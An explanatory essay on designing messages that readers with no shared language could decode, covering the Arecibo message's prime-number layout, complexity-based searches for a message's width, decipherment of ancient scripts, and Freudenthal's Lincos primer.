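# Designing messages that unknown future minds can decode without a shared language

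## The problem of writing for a reader who shares no language with you

A one-way message is one whose reader can never reply to the sender, even to ask what it means. Much writing becomes one-way when its author dies, but it usually stays readable because somebody still knows the language. Writing a one-way message is much harder when the sender and reader have no language in common and never will.

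People have proposed solutions for about two centuries. Coyne recounts that the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss suggested planting a vast forest in Siberia in the shape of triangles and squares, so that watchers on other worlds would see that someone here knew Pythagoras' theorem. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a picture of 210 bytes towards a star cluster in Hercules. In 1991 Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US Department of Energy, convened thirteen specialists to design a warning for a nuclear waste store in New Mexico. People would have to understand the warning for 10,000 years, which posed much the same design problem as a message to aliens. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) lists among the thirteen Frank Drake, the astronomer whose early test message was the basis of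 the Arecibo picture.

In NASA's *Archaeology Anthropology and Interstellar Communication* (2015), Richard Saint-Gelais, who studies signs and their interpretation, describes the goal as a self-interpreting message, one that contains what its reader needs to work out its meaning. He calls this a paradox, because understanding a sign normally depends on things outside it. When he draws two triangles on a blackboard, base to base and pointing left and right, his students are baffled until he asks them to imagine the drawing in an elevator and they recognise the symbol for opening the doors. Elevators are part of the common ground between him and his students, meaning what sender and reader both know or assume about the world before the message arrives.

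### Three kinds of reader

Listeners at other stars may have no biology or history in common with humans. Deliberately sending signals to them is called METI, for messaging extraterrestrial intelligence. The sender can most safely assume that listeners know numbers and some physics, because anyone who picks up a radio message has built a receiver, and it is hard to see how they could do that without such knowledge. The Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal, in *Towards a Cosmic Language* (1980), went further and assumed that his readers would resemble humans in their mental abilities, though perhaps not in their bodies.

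In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky tried to give a reason to expect alien minds to resemble ours. He and a student had worked through the simplest Turing machines, which are abstract computers defined by short lists of rules. Many of the first few thousand stopped, erased their input or got stuck in a loop. All the ones that did anything interesting counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky concluded that any mind that develops by trying out simple processes will come upon arithmetic early, because every alternative that resembles arithmetic is far more complicated. He extended the argument to the ideas of objects, causes and goals, which he thought any problem-solver short of time and materials would find useful. He called his arguments very weak and thought they might hold only for the fairly early stages of a mind's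 evolution.

Even if Minsky is right about arithmetic, understanding the arithmetic in a message may not help a reader decode the rest. The anthropologist Ben Finney and the historian Jerry Bentley, writing in the same NASA volume, point out that European scholars understood the numbers and calendar of the ancient Maya long before they could read the rest of the script. This early success misled them into expecting more astronomy. Some thought a carved altar at Copan recorded an astronomers' congress, but later scholars found that it shows sixteen of the city's rulers.

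People in the deep future will share far more with the sender, including a human body and face, the same planet and its night sky. Trauth and colleagues report the work of two design teams that relied on all of these for their markers, which are lasting physical objects that warn people about a buried hazard. One team wanted pictures of human faces showing horror and sickness, and both wanted star charts from which a reader could work out how long ago the site had closed. Neither team counted on the United States lasting, but the team that chose the faces assumed that scholars able to translate old languages would exist somewhere in the world, since literacy has never died out in the 6,000 years since it began.

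Over such spans, people often forget what a thing was for. In *Showing Off to the Universe*, Wolfram (2018) describes looking at wooden models from an Egyptian tomb. He recognised the cows, the scrolls and the boat with its oars, but had no idea what the objects at the ends of the boat were for.

Artificial minds are the hardest readers to generalise about, because what they share with humans depends on how they came to be. A system trained on human writing would have more in common with the sender than any alien would, but one that came out of an unknown process might share only the ability to compute. It might not even store its knowledge in anything like words. A present-day neural network represents a text, an image or another input as a list of numbers called an embedding, and two networks can use quite different lists for the same sentence. Minsky's argument would apply to such minds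 if they had to solve problems with limited resources. But computing power alone guarantees little. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram gives the example of the weather, which he thinks performs sophisticated computations but has no purposes that we can obviously attribute to it. A designer can therefore be more confident that a reader will understand arithmetic than that it will understand the idea of danger or of a request.

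### Five steps from signal to meaning

Any reader has to notice that there is a message, find its units, and work out its grammar, what its symbols refer to, and what the sender wanted. Suppose someone buries poison and sets a fired-clay tablet in the soil above it. The tablet has three signs in a row, which stand for DIG, NOT and DEADLY. In the sender's language, a negation follows the word it negates, so the line means "do not dig, deadly".

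A digger who doesn't notice the message on a tablet sees a flat stone and carries on. Douglas Hofstadter, in *When Is One Thing Not Always the Same?*, uses the term "frame message" for whatever in an object's form leads people to look for a message in it. His example is a sealed bottle on a beach with a dry piece of paper inside, which makes the finder curious before any writing is visible. The cue has to come from the object's shape and setting. Labeling the tablet as a message in writing would be useless, because only someone who already thought it was one would try to read the label.

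After seeing that the marks are deliberate, the digger must still decide which differences between them matter. If the sign for NOT is a small hook, for example, a reader may mistake it for a chip in the clay and see only DIG and DEADLY. Turkish has one letter i with a dot and another without, and Saint-Gelais remarks that a tourist may think the writer omitted the dot in haste. Scholars working on Linear B, a script found on clay tablets in Crete, similarly struggled to tell rare signs from variants of common ones. Senders can help by using delimiters, which are symbols or pauses that mark where one unit of a message ends and the next begins.

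Readers can make progress on grammar before they know what anything means. Alice Kober, and later Michael Ventris, sorted Linear B words that began alike but ended differently, and inferred from the endings how the language marked such things as gender and number, without yet knowing what language it was. On the tablet, a reader who has found all three signs but assumes that a negation comes before its word will get "dig, not deadly". A delimiter, such as a wide gap after the second sign, would have made that reading less likely.

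The next problem is grounding, the link between a symbol and the thing in the world it stands for. More than 10,000 Etruscan funerary inscriptions survive in a script close to early Greek, so scholars can pronounce them, but according to the Maya specialist Michael Coe, whom Finney and Bentley follow, nobody has translated the language. A reader in that position might work out that the tablet forbids some action because of some quality, but never learn that the action is digging. If the sender adds a picture of a skull, the reader may conclude that digging here kills, or that the dead lie here and nobody should disturb them. This is underdetermination, where several incompatible readings fit the same message equally well. The reader then chooses between them using a prior, an estimate made before decoding of how plausible each possible meaning is. Readers whose own people bury their dead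 under inscribed stones will probably decide the site is a grave, and archaeologists among them may well excavate it.

A reader can also translate every word correctly and misjudge what the sender wanted. Someone protecting a tomb or a hoard of gold might write the same warning, so a reader could take it for a curse or a bluff. The Sandia study assumed that people who know what is buried and how dangerous it is will leave it alone. That is reasonable for readers who believe the warning, but not for those who suspect a trick.

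In practice, decipherers do not follow these steps strictly in order. Saint-Gelais describes readers moving back and forth, using a guess about the whole sentence to work out the function of a single word. The order still matters to a designer because early mistakes affect later steps. With only three signs, a reader who has dismissed the hook as damage is unlikely to recognize the negation later.

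### Cryptography in reverse

Coyne notes that children learn their first language from mimicry, context and feedback. An adult abroad can point at something and wait for its name, or use a dictionary. The sender of a one-way message can offer none of these aids. Pointing works only when both parties can see the same scene, and feedback requires a reply. An exchange with someone near a star a hundred light-years away would take two centuries, and a reader in the future cannot reply to the sender at all.

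The Rosetta Stone provided a known language, Greek, beside two Egyptian scripts. Even so, Jean-François Champollion needed his knowledge of Coptic, a descendant of ancient Egyptian, to read the hieroglyphs. Ventris deciphered Linear B without a bilingual text, but he could recognise the language it recorded, an early form of Greek. Coe maintains that nobody has ever translated a script without knowing the language it records.

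The sender can still make the text as easy to break as possible. Freudenthal observed that people design diplomatic and military codes to resist anyone without the key, and he wanted the opposite. David Kahn, a historian of codes whom Coyne quotes, called this "a kind of cryptography in reverse", or anticryptography. *Xenology*, an introduction to the study of extraterrestrial life, recommends simple coding and a great deal of repetition. Repetition and regular order weaken a cipher because codebreakers exploit them, so a sender writing for strangers wants as much of both as the message will hold. The archaeologist Kathryn Denning, also in the NASA volume, proposes finding out what makes a message decipherable and then composing messages with those properties.

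A codebreaker knows the work is done when it produces a sentence in German or Russian. The reader of a one-way message can't confirm an interpretation this way, because there is no known language to check it against.

Saint-Gelais doubts that any amount of help can free a message from assumptions, since each hint is another sign for the reader to interpret. Hofstadter agrees that a sender cannot spell out all the decoding instructions, but he denies that this leads to an endless regress, because brains are physical systems that treat some patterns as messages without being told how. If other minds respond to the same patterns in the same way, he argues, we can fairly say that the meaning is in the message. The two positions are closer than they seem, since both make success depend on the unknown degree to which the reader's mind resembles the sender's.

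### A lesson or a library

Designers have followed two strategies. One is to include a primer, a lesson that teaches the message's symbols through ordered examples. It starts with something the reader almost certainly knows and adds new symbols a few at a time. For example, it might show two dots, an unknown sign and two more dots, then repeat the pattern with three dots on each side and then with five. This should suggest that the sign means "equals". Because the sender controls the order, a reader can test each guess against the next example. However, primers take up a lot of space. Freudenthal, whose language Lincos is the best-known primer, estimated that teaching about two hundred words beyond mathematics and logic would fill a volume of several hundred pages.

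The other strategy is to send a corpus, a large body of text or signals not written as a lesson. In *What Do You Say to An Extraterrestrial?*, the astronomer Seth Shostak proposed transmitting the contents of Google's servers, which he calculated would take no more than half a year by microwave or two days by infrared laser. He argued that with so much redundant material, clever readers could decipher it for themselves. In HowStuffWorks' *Communicating With Aliens Is Hard. Communicating With Alien AI Could Be Harder*, he gives the same advice for machine readers, which is to supply as much data as possible and let them work out the rest. His plan needs a self-bootstrapping corpus, meaning one that readers can understand using only its internal patterns and what they already know.

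Hofstadter uses an engraved metal plaque to show why length helps. Two dots convey nothing, but rows of 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 dots let a reader see that each row from the third on is the sum of the two before it, and continue the series. Yet he also thought that if someone sent a DNA sequence as abstract symbols, without the molecule, a reader would have virtually no chance of ever getting from it to the organism. Patterns inside a text can show how its symbols relate to one another. The main dispute between the two strategies is whether those patterns can also supply the grounding.

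As evidence, Shostak claims that someone would eventually have read the Egyptian hieroglyphs without the Rosetta Stone because so many survive. This is a guess about what would have happened, and the Etruscan inscriptions count against it. In its favour, computers have since had some success at unsupervised translation, which is learning to translate between two languages without paired examples, though so far only between human languages.

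A sender can also combine a lesson with other material. The Cosmic Call transmissions, sent to a handful of stars in 1999 and 2003 according to Science Focus' *Alien contact*, drew on Lincos for their lesson. The primer in Smithsonian Magazine's *Annotated Cosmic Call Primer* has 23 pages on mathematics, science and biology, and drawings, texts, videos and songs followed it.

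## Making the format recoverable

Whether a message is a lesson or a library, it reaches the reader as one long line of symbols. The reader has to work out where each unit ends and how the units are arranged, for example in rows or on pages. Some senders mark the divisions. Freudenthal's Lincos uses pauses as punctuation, and *Testing SETI Message Designs* (2009) describes a blind test in which a reader found the delimiters, among other things. Pictures sent as a stream of bits are harder to divide because they usually have no symbol for the end of a row.

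### The Arecibo message

On 16 November 1974 the Arecibo Observatory sent 1,679 bits towards the star cluster M13. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2011) gives the rate as ten bits per second, with a 10 Hz shift in radio frequency distinguishing ones from zeros. Drake had drawn the message by shading squares on a grid. According to National Geographic, a three-minute transmission at that speed gave him at most 1,800 squares. The observatory's account, *The Arecibo message of November, 1974* (1975), lists what he and his colleagues included: a counting scheme, five chemical elements, the components of DNA and its double helix, a human being, the solar system and the telescope.

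The picture has 23 columns and 73 rows, and the clue to these dimensions is the message's length of 1,679 bits. Because 23 and 73 are both prime, the only rectangle the bits can fill, apart from a single line, measures 23 one way and 73 the other. A message one bit longer would have filled a rectangle at 38 different widths.

A bar about two squares wide, running down seventeen rows in the middle of the DNA drawing, shows the effect of the width. When the reader starts a new row every 23 bits, the bar's pieces line up vertically. With rows of 24, each row takes in one bit too many, so every piece lands one square to the left of the piece above and the bar slants. *Local Compositional Complexity* (2025) notes that people can no longer make out the shapes once the width is off by more than about one bit. With rows of 73, each row holds three of the picture's rows and four squares of the next,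 so the bar breaks into scattered dots and the human figure disappears.

*SETI in vivo* (2017) points out that the prime factors only hint at a rectangle, and that a reader could instead arrange the same bits in a spiral or a three-dimensional block. The hint also works only for someone who receives every bit, and the observatory broadcast the message once. A reader who missed the first bit would count 1,678, whose prime factors, 2 and 839, suggest a strip two squares wide.

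Later designers varied this method. The pictures sent to the star Altair in 1983 were 71 squares wide and 71 high, so the recipient doesn't have to work out which factor is the width. A practice message described in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017) is 7 × 359 × 757 bits long, which divides into seven pages of equal size.

### Searching for the width

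A reader can also look for the width in the picture itself. At the right width, neighbouring squares tend to match and shapes repeat, so the picture should have a shorter description than a scrambled version. Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a procedure in *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*.

The usual measure of a string's shortest description is its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print the string and stop. A very short program can print a million zeros, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. No general procedure can calculate K exactly, so anyone using it needs an estimate.

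Zenil and his coauthors use the block decomposition method. It relies on a catalogue made in advance by running enormous numbers of tiny programs and counting how often each small pattern comes out. A pattern that many programs print counts as simple, and its estimated complexity is minus the base-2 logarithm of its frequency. The reader cuts the message into blocks, typically four squares by four, looks each one up and adds:

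*estimate = sum over the distinct blocks of (complexity of the block + log₂ of the number of copies)*

Sixty-four blank blocks, for example, add six more bits to the total than one does. A layout that groups its blank areas and repeats the same shapes therefore has a low total.

To find the width of the Arecibo picture, the reader writes the stream out at one width after another, dropping up to 1 per cent of the bits if the last row is incomplete. The reader then calculates the estimate for each arrangement and divides it by the number of possible positions for a four-by-four block, since the arrangements differ in shape. The reader plots this score against width and looks for sharp drops, as most widths look nearly random. The true width should be among the drops, but its multiples may be too. For instance, a width of 46 puts two rows of the original side by side in each row, which gives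 two squashed copies of the picture.

In the 2023 experiments the correct Arecibo width coincided with one of the drops. Zenil and colleagues then tried six other images, and the block estimate ranked the correct dimension first for four of them and in the top three for all six. In a larger trial with 102 photographs and drawings, choosing the dimension with the lowest score gave the correct answer about 80 per cent of the time.

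The same search can find units in text. Zenil, Abrahão and Ozelim (2024), in *Non-Random Data Encodes Its Geometric and Topological Dimensions*, joined 402 characters of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, each stored as eight bits, into one stream. A width of eight appeared among the low points, so a reader who knew no English could have shortlisted it as the length of a character. They also flattened a three-dimensional knee scan into a single stream. The scores spiked at 64, 128 and 192. One side of the scan is 64 long, and cutting the stream at that length let them search for the next dimension.

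A low score cannot show that a message exists, because a blank grid scores lower than any picture. *Local Compositional Complexity* instead looks for the highest score, using a measure that is low for both noise and simple repetition. The measure peaks at the correct Arecibo layout, though a width of 22 scores almost as high. This kind of search does not cover some formats. Hutson (2023), in *Here’s how we could begin decoding an alien message using math*, quotes the computer scientist Brian McConnell, who suggests that a message might be a database whose entries are lists, or lists of lists.

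### What the theorem covers

The 2024 paper also contains a theorem, which the paper presents as the foundation of a universal method. Write *y* for the content of the message, |*y*| for its length and *S* for the layout. The theorem has three conditions:

- K(*S*) becomes negligible compared with K(*y* given *S*), the complexity of the content for someone who already knows the layout.
- Any change to the content or layout that the reader tries out has a complexity of at most the order of log |*y*|.
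- K(*y* given *S*) itself becomes negligible compared with log |*y*|.

If these conditions hold, then as the message grows without limit, for almost all the altered versions, the probability that another computable method gives to the wrong content and layout becomes negligible compared with the probability that short programs give to the right content in the right layout. The first condition is included because a layout can be more complex than its content. Zenil and colleagues explain that, in that case, a reader who looks for the simplest overall account may recover the content but get the layout wrong.

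The third condition is very restrictive, so the theorem suits messages that are almost pure repetition. The base-2 logarithm of 1,679 is about 10.7, and nobody could describe a person, a telescope and the solar system in fewer than eleven bits. Strictly, the condition concerns an endless series of increasingly long messages, so a single message can't meet or break it. But a series of ordinary pictures would break it, because each larger picture adds detail roughly in proportion to its size.

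Even for those, it gives no message length at which the right answer must rank first, so it can't guarantee the right answer for any particular message. In *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods*, Zenil and Uthamacumaran (2026) acknowledge that nobody has established the conditions for any of the inscriptions they study.

The estimate also differs from K, the true complexity. A very short program can rewrite a stream at a different width, so K for the Arecibo message hardly depends on how the reader lays it out. The estimate drops sharply at some widths because it detects order inside small blocks but misses the same order when a wrong width spreads it out. The method's reliability therefore has to be tested by experiment.

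### Testing the estimate

For their 2026 paper, Zenil and Uthamacumaran ran a new search on the Arecibo message, over widths from 10 to 100. The lowest raw score was at 11, probably because of how the software they used handles the edges of the grid. It cuts the grid into four-by-four blocks and discards incomplete ones. At a width of 11 it ignores three of every eleven columns, a larger share than at any other width in the range, so it adds up fewer blocks.

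To correct for this, they rescaled each score between the lowest and highest values possible for its shape, which moved the minimum to a width of 23. They also shuffled the bits 99 times at each width, keeping the number of ones the same, to learn what score that shape produces by chance. At width 23, the real message was about ten standard deviations simpler than its shuffled versions, the largest gap at any width. They then ran the whole search on another 199 shuffled messages, and none produced so large a gap. This gives p = 0.005, the smallest value possible with 199 comparisons.

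The correction is reasonable and does not require knowing the correct width. Still, Zenil and Uthamacumaran knew the width was 23, and they turned to rescaling only after an exploratory search. A reader at another star who stopped at the raw score would have chosen the wrong width, 11 squares.

Errors in transmission weaken the result. The table gives the outcome of 99 trials at each level of damage, using the rescaled score.

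| Bits inverted | Width 23 ranked first | Width 23 in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 100% |
| 3% | 54% | 93% |
| 5% | 42% | 85% |
| 10% | 18% | 44% |
| 15% | 9% | 19% |

Seventeen wrong bits are enough to push the correct width out of first place about half the time, but it stays on the shortlist with many more errors than that. The prime factors can then help the reader choose, and Hutson quotes Douglas Vakoch, president of METI International, who suggests using primes to confirm a layout that the reader has found by other means. The two clues also fail under different conditions. Inverted bits make the complexity score less reliable but don't change the message's length. Missing bits do change the length, but if only the first few are lost, the picture shifts sideways and its rows are still 23 squares wide.

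Zenil and Uthamacumaran then studied records whose layout is partly known but whose meaning is not. The Phaistos Disc, a clay object from Bronze Age Crete, has signs stamped along a spiral on each face, with cut lines dividing them into 61 groups. They hid the lines and tried to restore them from the signs. On one face, their 30 best guesses included 15 of the 30 real divisions, about twice what chance would give. On the other, they found 7 of 29, no better than chance. The results improved to 20 of 30 and 16 of 29 when a model first learned from the divisions on the opposite face. The results without this training are more relevant here, because the reader of a one-way message has no solved half to learn from. They also looked for links between signs on neighbouring turns of the spiral and found no good evidence of them.

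In their other tests, they trained a model on some records and applied it to the rest, scoring it from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect ranking). For khipu, the knotted cords of the Andes, the model scored 0.86 at identifying which cluster of knots lay farthest along its cord. But when they hid which cord hung from which, they could restore only 8.75 per cent of the attachments from the knots, against 7.87 per cent by chance. The model scored 0.84 on line breaks in the Voynich manuscript, a book in an unread script, 0.81 on row breaks in Indus inscriptions, and 0.51 on line breaks in the Rongorongo tablets of Rapa Nui. On those tablets, two standard compression measures could detect whether all the lines ran in a consistent direction, but the block estimate could not.

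Egyptian hieroglyphs served as a control, since scholars can read them. The model scored 0.95 at identifying which signs stood one above the other, although shuffled labels gave 0.64.

An experiment by Zenil and Uthamacumaran with artificial records helps explain the uneven results. They generated rows of symbols in which each symbol had an 80 per cent chance of copying the one above it, and their test detected the layout in all 99 records. When they made the symbols independent but kept the same number of rows and columns, the test reported a layout in only one of 99. A layout can be detected only if it affects which symbols end up near each other. It does in a drawing, where a square usually resembles the one above it, but not in prose broken into lines to fit a page, where a word has little to do with the word above.

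### Compression and repetition

An engineer who pays for transmission time would normally compress the message first. But compression removes the predictable parts, such as the blank rows in the Arecibo picture, which make the correct width stand out from the others. According to *The Physical Limits of Communication*, a message sent with the greatest possible efficiency looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know the code, and if it is sent as electromagnetic radiation, it looks like the glow of a warm object. A reader might not notice such a message at all.

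Attached decompression instructions help only a reader who can already read them. Zenil and colleagues therefore advise senders of one-way messages to leave the messages uncompressed.

Repetition takes up still more time, but it helps a reader who tunes in late. If the sender broadcasts the Arecibo picture in a continuous loop, the reader can start listening anywhere and have every bit after one cycle. By sliding a longer recording along itself until it matches, the reader would find that the pattern repeats every 1,679 bits, which is the length they need to use the prime clue. They still wouldn't know where the picture begins, so the sender should put a delimiter between copies.

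Extra copies also let the reader correct errors. Suppose noise inverts one bit in ten, and the reader takes the majority value for each bit across three copies. The result is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong in the same place, which happens for 2.8 per cent of bits if the errors are independent. In the table above, this lower error rate raises the chance of finding the width on the shortlist from roughly 44 per cent to 93 per cent. The senders of the 1999 Cosmic Call similarly transmitted the scientific part three times at 100 bits per second, but sent the public's messages only once, at 2,000 bits per second.

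Enlarging the picture is another form of repetition. In the 2023 experiments, the signal marking the correct width of the ordinary Arecibo picture faded once random values had replaced more than 3 per cent of its bits. When Zenil and colleagues turned every square into a six-by-six block, the correct width remained visible with up to 60 per cent replaced. About half of the replaced bits keep their old value by chance, so the share of wrong bits is about half of each figure. Only the sender can enlarge the picture, because doing so requires knowing where the rows end. At Drake's ten bits per second, the enlarged message would have taken an hour and forty minutes to send.

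### From a layout to a meaning

A sender who wants strangers to recover the format should therefore transmit plain, uncompressed pictures of the same size, with large shapes and blank margins, and repeat them with a clear delimiter in between. Using a prime number of rows and a prime number of columns takes almost no extra effort and gives the reader a way to check the result. Before sending the message, it is also worth inverting some of its bits and running the sort of search described here to see whether the intended width stands out.

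With all this, the reader can recover a picture but not necessarily understand it. The 2024 paper says that its method recovers the meaning of a message, but by its definition an object has meaning when it is in the space its sender intended, which this report calls a layout. The 2023 paper uses "meaning" in the ordinary sense, and describes the meaning of the Arecibo drawings as almost impossible to recognise for someone without human context, especially someone without eyesight like ours.

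A reader who has recovered the picture still has much to work out. The top rows contain the numbers from one to ten in binary, each written downwards above a marker. Eight, nine and ten continue into a second column, which the reader has to notice without explanation. Further down, the number 14 appears beside the human figure. The reader is supposed to multiply it by the radio signal's wavelength, 12.6 centimetres, to get a height of 1.76 metres, but the picture contains no sign for multiplication or wavelength.

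## Teaching a vocabulary from arithmetic

A reader who has recovered the units of a message still has to learn what they mean. Freudenthal set out a way to teach this in his 1960 book, *Lincos: Design of a Language for Cosmic Intercourse*. Its four chapters cover mathematics, time, behaviour, and finally space, motion and mass. Freudenthal announced a second volume on matter, the Earth, life and more behaviour, but presumably never wrote it, according to Bassi's 1992 survey of the language, *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?* Nobody has broadcast Lincos itself, though the Cosmic Call drew on it.

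A Lincos broadcast would consist of radio signals of different lengths and wavelengths. On paper, Freudenthal represents them with ordinary mathematical signs and invented words, many of them shortened from Latin. A recipient at another star would receive "=" or "+" as a burst of tones that recurs between groups of pulses.

### Dots, numerals and variables

After a few loose words, the lesson starts with comparisons and sums. The sender repeats each pattern with many different numbers:

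- · · · · · > · · ·
- · · · < · · · · ·
- · · · · = · · · ·
- · · · · + · · = · · · · · ·

Each dot is a short pulse, so the number five arrives as five pulses. Freudenthal calls such words ideophonetic because they "both signify and represent their significance", a phrase that Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal’s Lincos, Part II* (2026) quotes from the book. Similarly, a longer pause marks a bigger break, so the sender can group the parts of a formula without teaching brackets. Most other words are arbitrary, and the reader has to infer their meanings from examples.

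Freudenthal explains why each line should contain only one unknown word. In a false start he describes, the reader receives four dots, the sign POF, two dots, the sign RIK, and six dots. He wants this to mean "four plus two equals six", but it could also mean "four equals two subtracted from six". More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because whenever *a* plus *b* equals *c*, *a* also equals *c* minus *b*. So he first introduces RIK without POF, in lines such as four dots, RIK, four dots. "Four subtracted from four" is a phrase and not a statement, which makes "equals" the better guess. Once the reader knows that word, the original line can teach "plus".

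Long rows of dots soon become clumsy, so the sender next equates them with binary numerals. One dot equals 1, two dots equal 10, three equal 11, and so on. Freudenthal chose binary because beings elsewhere may not have ten fingers. (The examples below use decimal numbers, as Bassi's do.)

To teach variables, the sender changes one number and keeps everything else the same. The reader receives 4+3>2+3, 4+13>2+13 and 4+1>2+1, followed by 4+a>2+a. Since *a* stands where the changing number stood, the reader should conclude that it can be any number.

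The reader learns logical words from pairs of formulas. If the second formula in each pair follows from the first, the word between them probably means "implies". Recurring fractions teach "and so on". One third in binary is 0.010101..., and a sign that replaces the endless remainder has few other plausible meanings. For a class such as the prime numbers, the reader first sees some numbers that belong and some that don't, and then a name for the class.

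The chapter also introduces questions. The line ?x x+2=7 is a request for the x such that x+2=7, and the book pairs it with the statement that if x+2=7, then x=5. At this stage nobody asks or answers, and the question mark only marks an unknown to find. By the end of the chapter the reader has words for "true" and "false". Latronico (2008), in *Communication Against Logical Form*, explains that Freudenthal treats truth as the set of true statements, so 2+2=4 would belong to it and 2+2=5 would not.

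### Time

A radio signal can show a duration by lasting that long. The second chapter has lines of the form Dur ——— = Sec 3, where the dash stands for a three-second tone. Suppose the reader's clock ticks four times a second. The tone labelled 3 lasts twelve ticks, one labelled 5 lasts twenty, and one labelled 10 lasts forty. The ratio of ticks to label is always four, so Sec is probably a unit four ticks long and Dur probably means duration. The sender repeats the lines on other wavelengths so that the reader can rule out pitch as the meaning of the numbers.

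Latronico mentions the objection that the relative motion of sender and reader would distort the tones, but he does not think this affects the project's philosophical interest. It would also matter little in practice. Neighbouring stars typically move at tens of kilometres per second relative to one another, which changes the length of a tone by about one part in ten thousand. All the tones stretch or shrink together, so their proportions stay the same.

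Next, the sender starts a clock that ticks on its own wavelength for the rest of the broadcast. The sender makes a noise, then states the clock times at which it began and ended, adds the new word Fit, and repeats the noise. After enough examples the reader should understand Fit as "happened". The sender can then refer to earlier parts of the broadcast by their clock times.

### Actors who talk about mathematics

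Freudenthal couldn't define human behaviour in terms of numbers and durations, so in the third chapter he presented it as what he called a sort of radio play. The actors, Ha, Hb, Hc and others, have no bodies, because the reader has no words for space yet. They can only speak, at first about mathematics, the only subject available.

In one of the first conversations, Ha says "?x 2x=5" to Hb. Hb says "5/2", and Ha says "Ben". The word for "says to" is Inq. The sender has already stated that Ha and Hb are not numbers, but the reader still has to work out that "Ha Inq Hb" is three words rather than one, and that the speaker's name comes first. Freudenthal includes many variations to make this clear. Later, after Ha has asked Hb a question, Hb asks Hc who asked it, and Hc answers "Ha".

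From the first conversation alone, Ben could simply mean "true". But the actors soon have another one, in which Ha asks for the x such that 4x=10 and Hb makes three attempts:

| Hb's answer | Is it a solution? | Is it in lowest terms? | Ha's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/4 | Yes | No | Mal |
| 1/4 | No | Yes | Mal |
| 5/2 | Yes | Yes | Ben |

Hb's first answer, 10/4, is true because four times 10/4 is 10, but Ha still responds with Mal, so the word can't mean "false". It can't mean "not in lowest terms" either, because 1/4 is in lowest terms and gets the same response. "Bad", as an expression of disapproval, is one meaning that covers both a wrong answer and a right answer in the wrong form.

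Ha doesn't approve of every true answer but never approves of a false one, so the reader might decide that Ben means "true and fully worked out", which is just a stricter kind of correctness.

Another dialogue, which Latronico transcribes, makes the distinction explicit. Ha asks how much 100+1 is, and Hb answers 100+1. Ha replies that the statement is true but that the event of Hb's saying it is bad, and then approves of the answer 101. Later examples extend Mal to unclear answers and to answers from a third actor whom nobody has asked. The uninvited answers teach the difference especially well because the same words would have been good from the actor who was asked, so a reader can't attribute the badness to any property of the answer itself.

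The rest of the chapter builds on these conversations. An actor recites numerals while dots go by, and another states that the first has counted. Refusals to answer introduce "wanting", and promises lead to "being obliged". A newcomer called Ba perceives events and makes unintelligible noises but can't speak or count, and the others class Ba as an animal. The actors also play games. In one, two players take turns choosing a number between one and ten, and the player who takes the running total past a hundred wins. In others, two players form an alliance and a third tries to break it by offering one of them a better deal. By the end, Ha can ask another actor to forget an overheard remark, and that actor can promise to try while doubting that anyone forgets on purpose.

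### What the reader has to bring

Bassi quotes Freudenthal as saying that "decoding Lincos would be an easy job", then lists what the reader would need. The reader must be able to receive radio signals and measure their length and frequency, have an intuitive grasp of arithmetic similar to ours, and recognize pauses as separators. The reader must also have a language. It may be quite unlike any human language, but its users must handle context and implication much as people do.

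The reader needs more context as the lesson goes on. A formula in the first chapter means the same thing wherever it appears. In the later conversations, the actors abbreviate, leave words out and quote one another loosely, so the reader has to keep track of who is speaking and what they have already said. The reader also has to recognise that actors such as Ha are fictional, and Bassi compares the reader to someone watching a play.

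Shells and Pebbles, following the historian Anna Lentink, notes that Freudenthal's reader knows the mathematics but not the language, the reverse of a pupil in an ordinary classroom. According to the essay, it is also no coincidence that Lincos starts with numbers and time, because Freudenthal's mentor, the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, held that the mind creates the natural numbers from its experience of one moment giving way to the next. But Freudenthal's book never mentions Brouwer, and a simpler explanation is that a radio signal can show pulses and durations but not a physical object such as a stone. Brouwer was also pessimistic about communication. He thought that a speaker could at best prompt a listener to form a similar thought, with no guarantee that the two would match.

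### Criticisms of Lincos

Bassi thinks Lincos is less systematic than one would expect of a language that grew out of formal logic. Freudenthal took his punctuation and variables from logic, but he didn't sort his vocabulary into grammatical classes. Each new word follows whatever pattern its examples show. For instance, a question about an unknown number starts with the question mark, but questions with "why" or "whether" have the same form as statements.

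The dialogue that teaches "perceive", which Latronico gives in full, supports Bassi on this point. Ha asks two questions with Utr ("whether") and one with Cur ("why"). None of them starts with the question mark, which appears only in the middle of one, as part of the phrase "knows what happened". A reader could probably still identify the questions from Hb's answers, which use the words for "true" and "false" for the "whether" questions and a word for "because" for the "why" question. Freudenthal also had a more regular form available. In his own article he turns "Did Ha say that 2+2=4?" into a request for the truth value of the statement that Ha said it.

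Bassi argues that these irregularities reveal a conflict between formal rigour and communication. Freudenthal presented Lincos as a step towards the universal logical language that Leibniz had imagined, but relied on the habits of natural languages whenever they were more convenient. Lentink (2025), in *The Cosmic Language*, argues that Freudenthal had several goals and saw a way to achieve them with a single work. The conflict is a serious weakness in a universal logical language but matters less in a message, because a reader can learn an irregular language from enough examples.

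Latronico criticises the teaching itself, pointing out that a finite set of examples never logically settles a general rule. If the sender has used "=" only with numbers up to five, the examples don't prove that it also works with six. The sample lines above also place "=" only between equal quantities, so it could mean "is not greater than". To rule that out, the reader has to ask why a sender who meant that would never show a smaller number on the left. Latronico concludes that the lesson depends on readers who ask what the sender intended. He is right, but this is a limit on all teaching by example, including teaching a child the word "stone" with a few stones.

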